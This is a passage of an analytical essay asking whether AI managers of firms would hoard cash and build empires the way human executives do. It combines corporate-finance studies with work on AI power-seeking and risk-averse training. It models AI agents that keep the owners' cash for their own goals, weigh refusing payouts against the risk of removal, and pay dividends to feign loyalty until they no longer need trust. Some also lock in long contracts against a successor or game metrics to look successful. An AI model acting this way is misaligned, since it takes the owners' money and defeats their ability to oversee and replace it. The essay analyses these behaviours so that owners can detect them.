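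The preference for later choices can be much stronger. Suppose an AI manager must commit the firm's cash to one of five projects. The projects come up one a month, and the manager can take the current one or wait for the next. Assume its values for the five projects are independent draws from the same distribution. The first project has a 20% chance of being its favourite, so the manager waits with a probability of 80%. To an investor, the firm would appear to be holding cash without investing it.

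An agent that prefers to have more choices later may take risks to get them. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, the random agent will tend to play, because playing may lead to more choices. This tendency is stronger if it commits to a plan at the start. By the same reasoning, an AI manager might prefer a reckless acquisition that would lead to many later decisions over government bonds that would require none.

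Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Both find that agents with unknown goals tend to favour having more options, but Gallow doubts that resources reliably provide them. That doubt is reasonable for technology or an AI system's own survival, but less convincing for a firm's cash, because keeping cash mostly postpones the choice of how to use it and so leaves options open. The argument can also support treating accumulation as a warning sign even if it establishes only a bias.

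### Rivals, courts and lenders

Tarsney's theorems rank some positions by how much power they give an agent. His Proposition 5 is that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

The proof compares two positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A protective position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. An ambitious position lets the agent raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6. Tarsney considers two kinds of agent, which he calls easy to please and hard to please:

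| Agent | Expected utility of the protective position | Expected utility of the ambitious position |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that seek power in Tarsney's sense may save resources or spend them, and Tarsney's assumptions about random goals don't determine which is more common. A manager that wants only to avoid bankruptcy might build up cash and sign long contracts, while one that cares only about a scientific breakthrough might spend every dollar on a laboratory. Both seek power in this sense, but an investor who looked only for excess cash would miss the second manager.

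Convergence predicts an agent's behavior better when the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent with little influence over events might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything of the kind. Seeking power there is usually risky and rules out some pleasant alternatives, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

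Most firms have many rivals. If a parcel company leaves its money in the bank while competitors build depots, it may lose customers. Courts can enforce the owners' rights, and competition authorities can block a merger. Lenders may limit what the firm can buy or sell, and can often demand repayment if it breaks the loan terms. Such a firm has no easy way to become dominant. Rivals also give it a reason to save, since it may need reserves to survive a price war, so they make it harder to predict whether the firm will accumulate resources.

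There are two exceptions. First, Jensen observed that large free cash flows tend to occur where competition is weak, so rivals may do least to restrain accumulation in the firms with the most cash to fund it. Second, how much power counts as nearly absolute depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that wants to cure every disease would need influence over much of the world. An agent that cares only about how one company handles its parcels might need little more than firm control of that company.

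### Goals that an agent can largely achieve

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* groups the conditions for a rational attempt at takeover by whether they concern the AI system's capacity to plan, the structure of its motives, or its incentives. An AI system that already runs a firm can presumably plan, so the uncertainty is mostly about its motives and incentives.

An important question about motives is how quickly additional resources stop helping. Suppose an agent has a task that it will either complete or fail, and that with r units of resources its probability of success is

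p(r) = 1 − e^(−r/10).

The agent succeeds 63% of the time with 10 units of resources, 95% with 30, and 99.8% with 60. It can try to get more resources, but the attempt has a 10% risk of ending in total failure, perhaps because the owners find out and replace the agent. Its chance of success if it tries is therefore 0.9 times the chance it would have with the larger amount.

| Attempt | Chance of success without trying | Chance of success if it tries | Is it worth trying? | Greatest acceptable risk |
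|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 30 units | 63% | 0.9 × 95% = 86% | Yes | 33% |
| From 30 to 60 units | 95% | 0.9 × 99.8% = 90% | No | 4.7% |

Now suppose the agent's output is proportional to its resources, and it wants as much output as possible. With 30 units it produces 30. If it tries for 60, it produces 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average, so the attempt is worth making. It would accept a risk of up to 50% to double its resources, however much it already had.

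An agent with an achievable task becomes more careful as it gets richer. With 30 units it fails only 5% of the time, so no amount of extra resources could justify a risk above 5%. With 60 units the limit is about 0.25%.

But like the agent with the 32 paperclips, it would still take more if there were no risk or downside. In a firm, we should expect such a manager to avoid bold grabs for resources, but it may keep cash for as long as nobody objects.

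The result also depends on the scale. If the formula had 100 in place of 10, the agent's chance of success would be 26% with 30 units and 45% with 60, so trying for 60 at a 10% risk would raise its chance from 26% to about 41%. Owners would therefore need to know how much is enough for their AI manager and whether the firm already has that much.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for resources to promote a goal. One possible account is that resources promote a goal when they make the agent more likely to achieve it. This fits a task that either succeeds or fails, but it fits less well with a goal such as profit, where there is always more to get.

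Some researchers want to give AI systems preferences like those of the more careful agent. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes training them to value wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which has the same form as the formula above. In its example, an AI system has a 50% chance of seizing vast resources and a 51% chance that humans will honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. With this utility function, the system would cooperate for about $394. A system that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half of what it hoped to seize, even if payment were certain. The method fails if the system is so confident it can seize the resources that it cannot consider payment more likely.

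Some evidence suggests that training can produce such preferences. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a character for whom money, compute and other assets have steeply diminishing value, and trained four language models to act as though they were always given that description. This made the models substantially more willing to choose a likely, moderate payoff over an unlikely, enormous one, though the results varied between models. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time in unfamiliar kinds of test, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on examples of such choices. For the two Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well, and character training made one of them too cautious when the decision to take a gamble was a close one.

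In the Gemma models, the preference carried over strongly to hours of computing time but more weakly to a user's money. This matters because a firm's cash belongs to other people, and an AI manager might not treat it as it treats its own. A firm's size is another difficulty. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can only feasibly train this kind of caution on small gambles. Dhoot and colleagues report that, in that earlier work, the caution carried over only partly to much larger gambles.

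### Deadlines and patience

Gathering resources takes time. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. The agent has no reason to hoard money or invent new technology first, because doing so would delay the milk.

A deadline has a similar effect. An agent that must refit a depot by December has no use for money that will arrive in March. It has a reason to keep a reserve against delays, but less so as the work nears completion. The deadline has this effect only if the agent cares about nothing after December. If it expects another task in January and cares about that too, it has a reason to finish the year with money in the bank. A series of annual targets could therefore lead to as much accumulation as a single permanent target.

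Discounting works much like risk. Suppose the agent with the achievable task can safely increase its resources by postponing the task for a year, but gives success next year 10% less weight than success now. The calculation is the same as for the 10% risk of failure, so the agent will wait a year to go from 10 units to 30, but not from 30 to 60. An agent whose output is proportional to its resources will wait in both cases.

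An agent that does not discount future rewards would wait as long as necessary for almost any improvement. Turner and colleagues conjectured that resource accumulation would be optimal for this kind of agent. Owners who require a 10% return are much less patient, so they and the agent could disagree about how much cash the firm should retain even if they had the same final goals.

Training an agent to be less patient might reduce this conflict but create another. Dhoot and colleagues tried to change only their four models' attitude to risk, but found that all four also came to prefer more immediate rewards. A manager with that preference may hoard less, but it may also neglect investments that take years to pay off.

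### What it costs to get resources

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that extra options cannot make an agent worse off if its existing options keep their value and become no harder to use. In practice, resources often come with drawbacks and constraints. Gallow mentions that a longer list of options takes more time to consider, and that having more than others may cause resentment.

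Gallow also points out that he would find a billion dollars useful but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire. He values the money less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail. Some people have suggested to him that acquiring resources would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can assume that the drawbacks are small without assuming something about the agent's desires.

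How much an AI manager must do or give up to get money for a firm depends heavily on where the money comes from. It has to persuade investors if it sells shares, and accept the lenders' terms if it borrows. Gallow's objection applies well to both cases, since the manager may decide that the money is not worth the trouble. But in a profitable firm that already has more cash than it needs, money arrives every day and the manager only has to keep it. This is unlikely to take much effort, whatever the manager wants. The main drawbacks are losing what it could have achieved by spending the money at once and dealing with any trouble the owners make.

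Paying the money out could also harm the manager. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* analyses agents that must stop acting when their resources run out. This threat changes how much risk they take, and can make their incentives conflict with the aims of the people who commissioned them. A shareholder with stakes in fifty companies can withstand the failure of one, but an AI system that would lose its position if the firm went bankrupt may want a much bigger reserve than that shareholder would choose.

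### Values that restrain an agent

An agent may also leave resources alone because it objects to taking more than their owners have authorized. Tarsney assumes that agents have no such objections, and admits that if the objections can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that an investor with no information about an agent should consider it equally likely to be attracted or averse to power, and then the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. But an investor would rarely know so little, because developers try to make their systems respect limits.

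The necessary strength of the objection depends on the agent's other goals. Suppose the agent with the achievable task considers taking unauthorized resources as bad as losing 5 percentage points of its chance of success. This would stop it from going from 30 units to 60 even if there were no risk, because it would gain only 4.7 points, but would not stop it from going from 10 to 30, which would gain it 32 points.

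If output is proportional to resources, a large enough gain in resources outweighs any fixed objection. An objection worth 25 units of output would stop the agent from taking resources that yield 20 units, but not resources that yield 30. Thorstad describes an extreme case he calls rapid swamping, where an agent values its other goals so much that achievable success would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect training to produce such agents. A smaller version, in which commercial success outweighs a mild reluctance to exceed a budget, seems considerably more likely.

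An AI manager's objection to unauthorized taking or to coercion would not prevent accumulation that the owners have allowed, perhaps without thinking about it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared language models' preferences among outcomes with how much power each outcome would give an AI system. Larger models strongly tended to disfavour outcomes that gave the AI coercive power, the kind that requires physical force, and moderately tended to favour outcomes that gave it other kinds of power. This is reassuring about violence, but a firm's cash, data centres and contacts are not coercive. An AI manager's values would prevent it from building these up only if they included the owners' interest in getting their money back.

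### What different mandates predict

The ambition of the goal also matters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that some goals are more likely than others to lead to power-seeking in practice, and that an ambitious goal may give an agent more reason to seek control of its surroundings. In business, however, the wording of a mandate can matter as much as its ambition. An AI manager told to increase profit would build the branches that earned 6% in the earlier example, because they would add $6 million a year. If told to maximize the value of payouts to owners who require 10%, it would return the $100 million to them.

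The predictions below assume that the mandate is the agent's only final goal and that the agent may keep any cash the owners do not ask for. A system that learned a somewhat different goal in training might behave differently.

| Mandate | What limits accumulation | Predicted accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Refit 40 depots within one year | The task ends, and so does any use for money | A reserve against delays, with no reason to resist returning what is left |
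| Deliver 98% of parcels on time for five years | Extra resources soon stop helping, and the end date is known | A large reserve early on, which the agent has less reason to keep as the end approaches |
| Keep the parcel service running indefinitely | Extra resources help less and less, but there is no end date | Steady retention where it is safe, with few risky attempts to expand |
| Maximize the present value of payouts, at a 10% required return | Money is worth more to the owners than a poor project would be | Heavy investment while good projects last, then payout of free cash flow |
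| Increase profit within a fixed budget and debt limit | The limits, if the agent respects them | Accumulation up to the limits, and pressure on the owners to raise them |
| Increase profit without limit or end date | Only rivals, courts, lenders and the risk of dismissal | Retention of nearly all earnings, projects that earn less than the cost of capital, and a willingness to take large risks for more |

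## Which warning signs depend on human motives?

Investors learned the usual warning signs of empire building by watching people. Each sign depends partly on what human managers want for themselves, or on mistakes they tend to make. If an AI manager lacks the motive, the sign should become rarer, unless something else also produces it. Its absence then becomes less reassuring. For example, an investor might be reassured when a human chief executive does without a corporate jet. Whether or not an AI manager served its owners, it would have no use for a jet, so the investor would learn nothing from the lack of one.

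### Pay and promotion

Chief executives of larger firms earn more. Murphy (1999), in *Executive Compensation*, cites American data from 1973 to 1983 in which firms that were 10% larger paid their chief executives about 3% more in cash. At that rate, a chief executive who doubled the firm's sales by buying a rival could hope for a raise of about 23%, even if the purchase made shareholders poorer.

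The link between firm size and managers' pay is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. Larger firms may hire better-qualified managers, as Murphy points out, in which case a manager would not necessarily earn more by making a firm bigger. The link also varies a lot. In financial services, a firm 10% larger paid about 3% more in the 1970s but only about 1% more in the early 1990s. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, found that the median pay of top executives at large firms was remarkably flat from the late 1940s to the 1970s, and only weakly related to the overall growth of firms. The relationship was much stronger over the next thirty years.

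Contracts that pay executives for growth are better evidence. Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues (2025), in *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied about 1,200 of the largest listed American firms from 2007 to 2017. Over a third explicitly tied bonuses to the firm's size, nearly always measured by revenue. Firms with these bonuses were 25% more likely to make an acquisition in a given year. The extra deals were mostly worth about 1 to 2% of the buyer's own value, the right size for reaching a growth target of a few percent. The bonuses did not make large deals more likely.

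A board that wanted growth might both offer growth bonuses and approve more acquisitions, so Bakke and colleagues used changes in the exchange rate, which affect the executives' incentive but not the board's wishes. When the dollar weakens, an exporter's foreign sales are worth more in dollars, which brings it closer to its revenue target without an acquisition. In years when the dollar fell by at least 5%, exporters with growth bonuses cut back on acquisitions, compared both with exporters that had no such bonuses and with non-exporters that did. This is hard to explain unless executives were buying companies to reach their targets.

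When a firm with growth bonuses announced an acquisition, its share price fell by 0.21% on average, whereas other buyers' share prices rose by 0.64%.

An AI manager would presumably not care about a bonus, but its owners might give it the same revenue target that a human manager's bonus depends on. Fewer than 3% of the bonus contracts that Bakke and colleagues examined used terms such as "organic" or "M&A", and almost no firm excluded purchased growth when calculating bonuses. If an AI manager were told to raise revenue by 5% and had managed only 3%, it could buy the other 2% as a human would, without wanting anything for itself. Small acquisitions that just reach a revenue target would therefore still be a warning sign, but mainly of a badly chosen target. The owners could change the target, which is easier than changing what a manager wants.

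The prospect of promotion gives junior staff a reason to want their firm to grow. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (2022) quotes a 1988 review in which George Baker, Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy observed that most organizations use promotion as their main incentive. Jensen drew on Baker's work to argue that this creates a strong bias toward growth, because the firm needs new positions to promote people into. Suppose a firm has 100 senior posts and people hold each one for ten years, so about 10 fall vacant each year. Junior managers will have 15 openings to compete for if the firm grows by 5%, but only 5 if it shrinks by 5%.

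AI systems that do not want to be promoted would not create this pressure to expand. But a firm with an AI manager may still employ thousands of people who do want to be promoted, and those people may recommend expansion in the reports the AI manager reads.

### Perquisites

Jensen and Meckling explained perquisites using the example of an owner who runs his own firm and sells 5% of it to outsiders. When he spends a dollar of the firm's money on himself, he now loses only 95 cents, so he will buy comforts that he values at 96 cents and would previously have gone without. The temptation increases as his stake falls, and an executive with a 5% stake loses only 5 cents for every dollar the firm spends on a perquisite. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large public firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company.

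Jensen and Meckling's examples include office furnishings, charitable contributions, buying supplies from friends, and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". Most would not tempt an AI manager, but the computer might. A human executive in 1976 would have wanted it for fun, but an AI manager could use it to pursue almost any goal. An AI manager that owned no shares would lose nothing if the firm bought too much compute, unless it cared about the owners' money.

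Excessive spending on compute is much harder to spot than a corporate jet. In Jensen and Meckling's model, a computer is useful up to a point, and only the spending beyond that point is a perquisite. Suppose the first $40 million a firm spends on compute brings in $60 million, and the next $10 million brings in $4 million. The owners lose $6 million on that last $10 million, but the accounts show $50 million spent and $64 million earned, which looks like a good investment.

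### Diversification as job insurance

A conglomerate merger joins firms in unrelated businesses, which usually makes the combined firm less risky. Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, pointed out that shareholders do not need a merger to reduce their risk, because they can buy shares in both businesses. Managers cannot spread their careers over many firms. Suppose two businesses each have an independent 10% chance of failing, and either could support the other. After a merger, the firm fails only if both businesses do, so the chance that the manager's employer fails drops from 10% to 1%.

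Amihud and Lev proposed that managers make conglomerate mergers for this reason, but researchers have disagreed about the evidence ever since. *The Effect Of The Degree Of Ownership Control On Firm Diversification* supports them, reporting that Fortune 500 firms controlled by managers were significantly more likely to make conglomerate mergers than firms with a strong owner. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, reanalysed Amihud and Lev's 1960s data, added data from the 1980s, and found no support for their conclusion in either. *Consequences of measurement problems in strategic management research* (2005) attributes the conflicting results largely to measurement error and concludes that earlier work had underestimated the effects.

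There is also evidence that diversification often isn't wasteful. Akbulut and Matsusaka's *50+ Years of Diversification Announcements* examined 4,764 mergers over 57 years and found that announcements of diversifying mergers created value on average. So an unrelated acquisition is only a weak sign of self-interest, even when a human makes it.

An AI manager has no career to protect, but it may need the firm to survive to achieve its goal. If it cares only about what this one firm does, it has as much reason to diversify as a human manager who depends on the salary, and perhaps more, because a human can find another job. However, a developer might sell the same AI system to hundreds of firms. If all the copies cared about the same overall result, the failure of one firm would matter little to them, and this reason to diversify would mostly disappear. They might still diversify to gather resources,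 as the parcel company's manager did when it expanded into car parks.

### Overconfidence

In 1986 the economist Richard Roll proposed the hubris hypothesis, which holds that many takeovers happen because the buyer's managers overestimate what the target is worth. Such managers may believe they are making shareholders richer.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, tested whether overconfident chief executives make more acquisitions. They classified a chief executive as overconfident if he held his stock options until the expiry date. His pay and reputation already depend heavily on the firm, so he would normally be wise to exercise the options early and put the money elsewhere. In a sample of large American companies from 1980 to 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under overconfident chief executives. For a firm that would otherwise have a 20% chance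 of making one, this means a chance of about 29%.

The effect was largest for diversifying mergers and in firms with plenty of cash and unused borrowing capacity. Investors also reacted significantly more negatively to the overconfident executives' bids. Malmendier and Tate found similar results with a second measure, newspaper descriptions of executives as "confident" or "optimistic".

Overconfident managers make nearly the same deals that free cash flow theory predicts for selfish ones, so when a cash-rich firm overpays for an unrelated business, its manager may be either selfish or overconfident. This matters for AI-run firms because overconfidence does not depend on any private benefit. An AI manager that cared only about the owners' wealth could still waste their money if it overestimated how much it could improve the companies it bought.

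Investors cannot judge an AI manager's overconfidence from its stock options, but its forecasts may be better evidence. The owners could require the system to record a forecast for every acquisition, including how sure it is, and compare the forecasts with the results. If the deals it calls 90% likely to succeed do so only 60% of the time, it is overconfident. The owners could also test it on a thousand old deals that it has not seen before, which nobody could do with a human chief executive.

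### Age and retirement

A chief executive of 63 may get little personal benefit from a factory that will take ten years to pay off. He also has less reason to worry about his reputation with future employers. Investors might therefore be suspicious if he cut long-term investment or made one last big acquisition to be remembered by. Murphy found that an executive's age, rather than the firm's performance, determined when he left the largest firms, while performance mattered more in smaller ones.

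An AI manager due to be replaced by a newer system might neglect the firm's future, as a departing executive might, if its goals covered only results during its own tenure. But many goals also cover what happens after the agent leaves. The parcel company's AI manager, for example, has the goal of on-time delivery, which includes deliveries made after its replacement takes over. It might therefore use its last months to sign ten-year leases and supply contracts that would make it hard for its successor to put costs before punctuality. So when a replacement date approaches, it might make sense to look for new long-term commitments as well as neglect.

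### The quiet life

Human managers do not all want to expand. Bertrand and Mullainathan studied what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws blocked a raider from merging with the target or selling its assets for three to five years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. If managers generally wanted to build empires, their firms should have grown after these laws passed.

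Each state's law applied to firms incorporated there, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. Both faced the same local economy, but only the first came under Delaware's 1988 law. Their data included over 224,000 yearly observations of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

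| What they measured | What happened under the laws |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Rose by about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Rose by about 4% |
| Chance that a firm closed or sold a plant in a given year, normally about 9% | Fell by about 2 percentage points |
| Chance that a plant was new to the firm in a given year, normally about 6.5% | Fell by about 2 percentage points |
| Size of the firm and capital spending | No significant change |
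| Productivity and return on capital | Fell |

These managers seem to have wanted an easier life. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one means finding a good project and learning a new business. Bertrand and Mullainathan found active empire building only in head offices and other support offices, where employment rose by about a tenth.

They suggest that studies of acquisitions find more empire building because managers who make acquisitions are not typical. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* reports that the same laws hurt operating performance only in industries with little competition, and that wages and overhead costs rose only there.

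An AI manager would probably not put off negotiating with a union or closing a factory because the task was stressful or tiring. Old plants kept open, generous wages and comfortable head offices should therefore be less common in AI-run firms, which would benefit owners. But wanting to avoid hard work also stops some human managers with a lot of spare cash from expanding their firms. The effort would not deter an AI manager that had a reason to expand, so the average AI-run firm might expand more than the average human-run one, even though its manager had no interest in pay or prestige.

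### Would an automated firm have any conflict of interest?

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing all of its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would share what they learned and follow a single plan. Patel argues that this would remove the usual conflicts that arise when employees pursue something other than Google's profits or lack the judgement to know what matters most. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

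The argument is quite convincing about relations among the staff. A copy with the same goal as the central AI has no reason to exaggerate its department's needs to get a promotion, and it doesn't want a bigger office than its neighbour. Such rivalries cost firms a lot of money.

But staff who agree with each other do not necessarily agree with the owners. If the central AI cares more about delivering parcels on time than about paying shareholders, so do all 30,000 copies. Patel acknowledges part of this in a note, where he expects the conflict between the firm's AI systems and its shareholders to get worse because the AI systems will know everything about the firm, while the shareholders will know about as little as they do now.

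Removing private benefits removes only one source of conflict. Jensen and Meckling measured an agent's damage by how far its decisions differ from those that would be best for the owners, whether the agent's motives are selfish or charitable. If an AI manager spends $100 million of free cash flow on malaria research that the owners did not ask for, the owners are $100 million poorer, even if they admire the cause.

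Agreement among the staff might also remove a safeguard. In a human firm, a finance director who wants the top job has a reason to tell the board that the chief executive's favourite project is losing money. AI copies with the same goal would have no such reason, unless the owners assigned some of them to find fault and rewarded them for it.

### Compute in place of headcount

Headcount would be a poor measure of empire building in an AI-run firm. Patel expects that once a firm has an AI system as good as a top engineer, another copy will cost pennies. A manager could start a million copies and stop them within hours, so owners could learn little from the number of copies about how much of their money the firm was using.

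Spending on compute is a better measure. Patel suggests that it could be worthwhile for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its central AI alone, so that the AI could simulate rivals' responses and compare thousands of strategies. That may be true, but shareholders would find it very hard to check. Some of the spending might resemble the head-office growth that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, with compute for planning and analysis taking the place of white-collar staff.

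Competition within the firm could also return in a new form. Patel raises the possibility of giving departments more capital and compute when they perform well. If a department's AI system had a goal that those resources would serve, it would have a reason to make its results look good, as a junior manager seeking promotion does. Even if no system had such a goal, the departments that happened to look best would grow, and the firm might gradually fill with systems that were good at looking successful.

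| Sign in a human-run firm | Form it might take in an AI-run firm | What owners could check |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount grows faster than value per share | Spending on compute grows faster than value per share | How much profit the latest increase in compute brought in |
| A swollen head office | A growing share of compute goes to planning and analysis | Whether forecasts improve when the planning budget rises |
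| Managers compete for staff and budgets | Departments compete for compute | Each department's profit after it pays the market price for its compute |
| A firm hires people it would struggle to lay off | Long contracts for chips, power and data centres | What it would cost to cancel them |

### Habits learned from people

An AI manager might also behave like an empire builder because language models learn from human writing, which includes annual reports, business books and admiring profiles of executives who made their companies huge. Patel's firm would deliberately copy a successful executive's judgement. The copy might recommend an acquisition because that is what the executive would do, without wanting the pay or prestige that motivated the original.

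Dhoot and colleagues' character training makes this more plausible. If a model can learn caution about money from a description of a cautious character, it could probably learn an executive's appetite for growth from thousands of descriptions of executives. But the researchers were trying to change the models' attitude to risk, and ordinary training on business writing might have a much weaker effect.

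Copying would make inherited overconfidence more expensive. Suppose a project would lose the owners $10 million, and managers' estimates of its value are normally distributed around that loss with a standard deviation of $20 million. If ten people estimate the value independently and the firm averages their answers, the average will be above zero only about 6% of the time. Ten copies of one AI system that all make the same error will favour the project about 31% of the time, the same as a single copy. A firm that consulted thousands of copies might therefore be very confident in a decision that had received no independent check.

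Owners could test whether an AI manager was imitating executives or accumulating resources for a further goal. They could offer it two projects with the same cash flows, risks and effects on the firm's future options, and describe one as a bold acquisition and the other as a dull maintenance contract. A system accumulating resources for a further goal would have no reason to prefer the acquisition, but one imitating executives might. Many of the warning signs used for human executives would still apply to an imitator, since it would tend to make the same kinds of deals as the people it learned from.

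## Would retained cash and resistance to payouts still be warning signs?

Retained cash should remain a warning sign in AI-run firms, although corporate jets do not. A manager that wants money spent on something its owners would not spend it on has a reason to keep cash they could use better, even if it does not enjoy running a large firm. Retained cash was never a very precise sign, because managers who serve their owners well also keep cash, and a manager with other aims may pay out whenever the owners ask.

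### Three managers and $100 million

Suppose a firm has $100 million of free cash. Its best remaining investment earns 6% a year, while its owners could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk. After a year, the money will have grown to $106 million if the firm keeps it, or $110 million if the firm pays it out and the owners invest it.

A faithful manager, whose only goal is the owners' wealth, pays out.

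An empire builder also values the firm's size. If he gives the owners' money full weight, he keeps the cash when the extra size is worth more than $4 million a year to him, or 4% of the cash. Few managers give the owners' money that much weight. A chief executive who owned 5% of the shares and cared only about himself would bear just $200,000 of the $4 million loss, so even a slight liking for size would be enough to make him keep the cash.

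Now suppose an AI agent runs the firm, and its final goal is a malaria vaccine. It can spend the money it controls on research, and the owners may give some of theirs to the same research. Let s be how much a dollar held by the owners does for the vaccine, compared with a dollar the agent controls. If the owners would give 20 cents of every dollar to equally good research and spend the rest on other things, s is 0.2. The agent compares 106 with 110 × s, so it keeps the cash whenever s is below 106/110, or about 0.96.

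| Manager | Value of keeping the cash | Value of paying it out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful manager | 106 | 110 | Pays out |
| Empire builder who values the extra size at 6 | 106 + 6 = 112 | 110 | Keeps it |
| Vaccine agent, if owners would give 20 cents per dollar | 106 | 22 | Keeps it |
| Vaccine agent, if owners would give 98 cents per dollar | 106 | 107.8 | Pays out |

The vaccine agent keeps the cash because its goal differs from the owners', not because it values size for its own sake. Even a small difference is enough. If the owners put 95 cents of every dollar they received toward the vaccine, the agent would still serve its goal slightly better by keeping the money.

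The empire builder and the vaccine agent would behave differently if the firm's projects got worse. The empire builder in the table pays out once the return inside the firm falls below 4%, because the extra size no longer makes up for the owners' loss. But a payout is worth only 22 to the vaccine agent when s is 0.2, so it would rather keep the $100 million even if it expected to lose three-quarters of the money. If a firm's opportunities get much worse and its payouts do not rise, a mild preference for size does not explain its behavior well.

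An agent that needs little more money to achieve its goal, like the earlier one with the achievable task, would gain little by keeping the cash. It might pay out just to avoid an argument.

### When refusing could cost the manager its position

So far the manager has been free to keep the cash. Suppose instead that the owners ask for it and may replace the vaccine agent if it refuses. Let s be 0.2, and let future control of the firm be worth 500 to the agent, in the same units as the 106. If the owners remove it, it gets nothing. Let q be the probability that they remove it for refusing. Its two options are worth:

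- paying out: 110 × 0.2 + 500 = 522
- refusing: (1 − q) × (106 + 500) = (1 − q) × 606

Paying out is better when q is above 1 − 522/606, or about 14%. If future control is worth V, the agent pays out when q is above (106 − 110s) / (106 + V). With s still at 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as V rises:

| Value of future control to the agent | Risk of removal above which it pays out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79% |
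| 100 | 41% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |

The more an agent values future control, the more obedient it may look. An agent with plans for the next thirty years might hand over the cash at the first sign that the owners are displeased, while an agent with modest plans might argue. Owners who treat obedience as proof of loyalty would then be most reassured by the agent that most wants to stay in charge.

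The top row describes an agent that expects a successor to take over soon and no longer needs its position. The threat of dismissal has little effect on it, so its last payout decision may reveal more than all the earlier ones.

The size of the request also affects whether the agent pays. Suppose the owners let cash build up for ten years and then ask for $1 billion at once, while future control is still worth 500. Paying out is worth 220 + 500 = 720 and refusing is worth (1 − q) × 1,560, so the agent refuses unless q, the risk of removal, is above 54%. Owners who ask for $100 million every year are much more likely to get it.

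The owners could also try to get the agent to pay out willingly by giving more to the vaccine. But in the first example they would have to give away about 96 cents of every dollar, which would leave them little better off than if the agent kept the money.

### Paying dividends to earn trust

Economists have considered a similar possibility for human insiders, the people who control a firm. *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 1998) compares two explanations of why insiders pay dividends to small shareholders. In the outcome model, small shareholders use their legal rights to force insiders to pay out cash. In the substitute model, insiders pay voluntarily to build a reputation for treating small shareholders decently, so that they can sell more shares later. This reputation is most valuable where shareholders have the weakest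 legal protection.

If shareholders extract dividends, as the outcome model holds, then dividends should be higher where shareholders have stronger legal rights. If insiders instead pay dividends as a substitute for legal protection, dividends should be lower there. La Porta and colleagues compared 4,000 companies in 33 countries, and their results supported the outcome model, which suggests that dividends depend heavily on whether shareholders can insist on them.

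*Stockholder Conflicts and Dividends* (Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu, 2012) found the opposite pattern within one country, among private Norwegian firms in which one owner or family held more than half of the shares. An owner with 51% receives about half of any dividend but keeps all of any cash he diverts to himself. An owner with 95% gains little by diverting cash, because nearly all of it would come to him as a dividend anyway. If controlling owners were opportunists, firms with 51% owners should therefore pay the smallest dividends.

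Firms paid out a larger share of earnings when the potential for conflict was greater, especially if they would need new money from small shareholders later. Payouts were also higher when the small shareholders were dispersed and therefore weak. Norway protects shareholders well, so the results may not hold where owners can take the firm's cash with impunity. But in a country with good basic protection, some owners do seem to pay out more to earn a good reputation.

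The expected reward for paying dividends could be something other than cheaper capital. *Reputation as a governance mechanism?*, a study of Taiwanese firms, describes a model by the economist Armando Gomes in which controlling owners refrain from diverting cash so that they can later sell some of their shares at a better price. An AI manager may have no shares to sell, but if it wants the owners to leave it in charge, it has a reason to pay dividends for as long as it needs their trust.

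An insider that is loyal only because it needs to raise money has no reason to stay loyal once it has raised enough. Until then, it behaves like a faithful insider. The owners of an AI-run firm should therefore give little weight to a long record of generous payouts if the manager could have lost its position by paying less.

### Honest reasons to keep cash

The faithful manager in the example has no good project and will never need the $100 million again. Real managers are seldom so sure.

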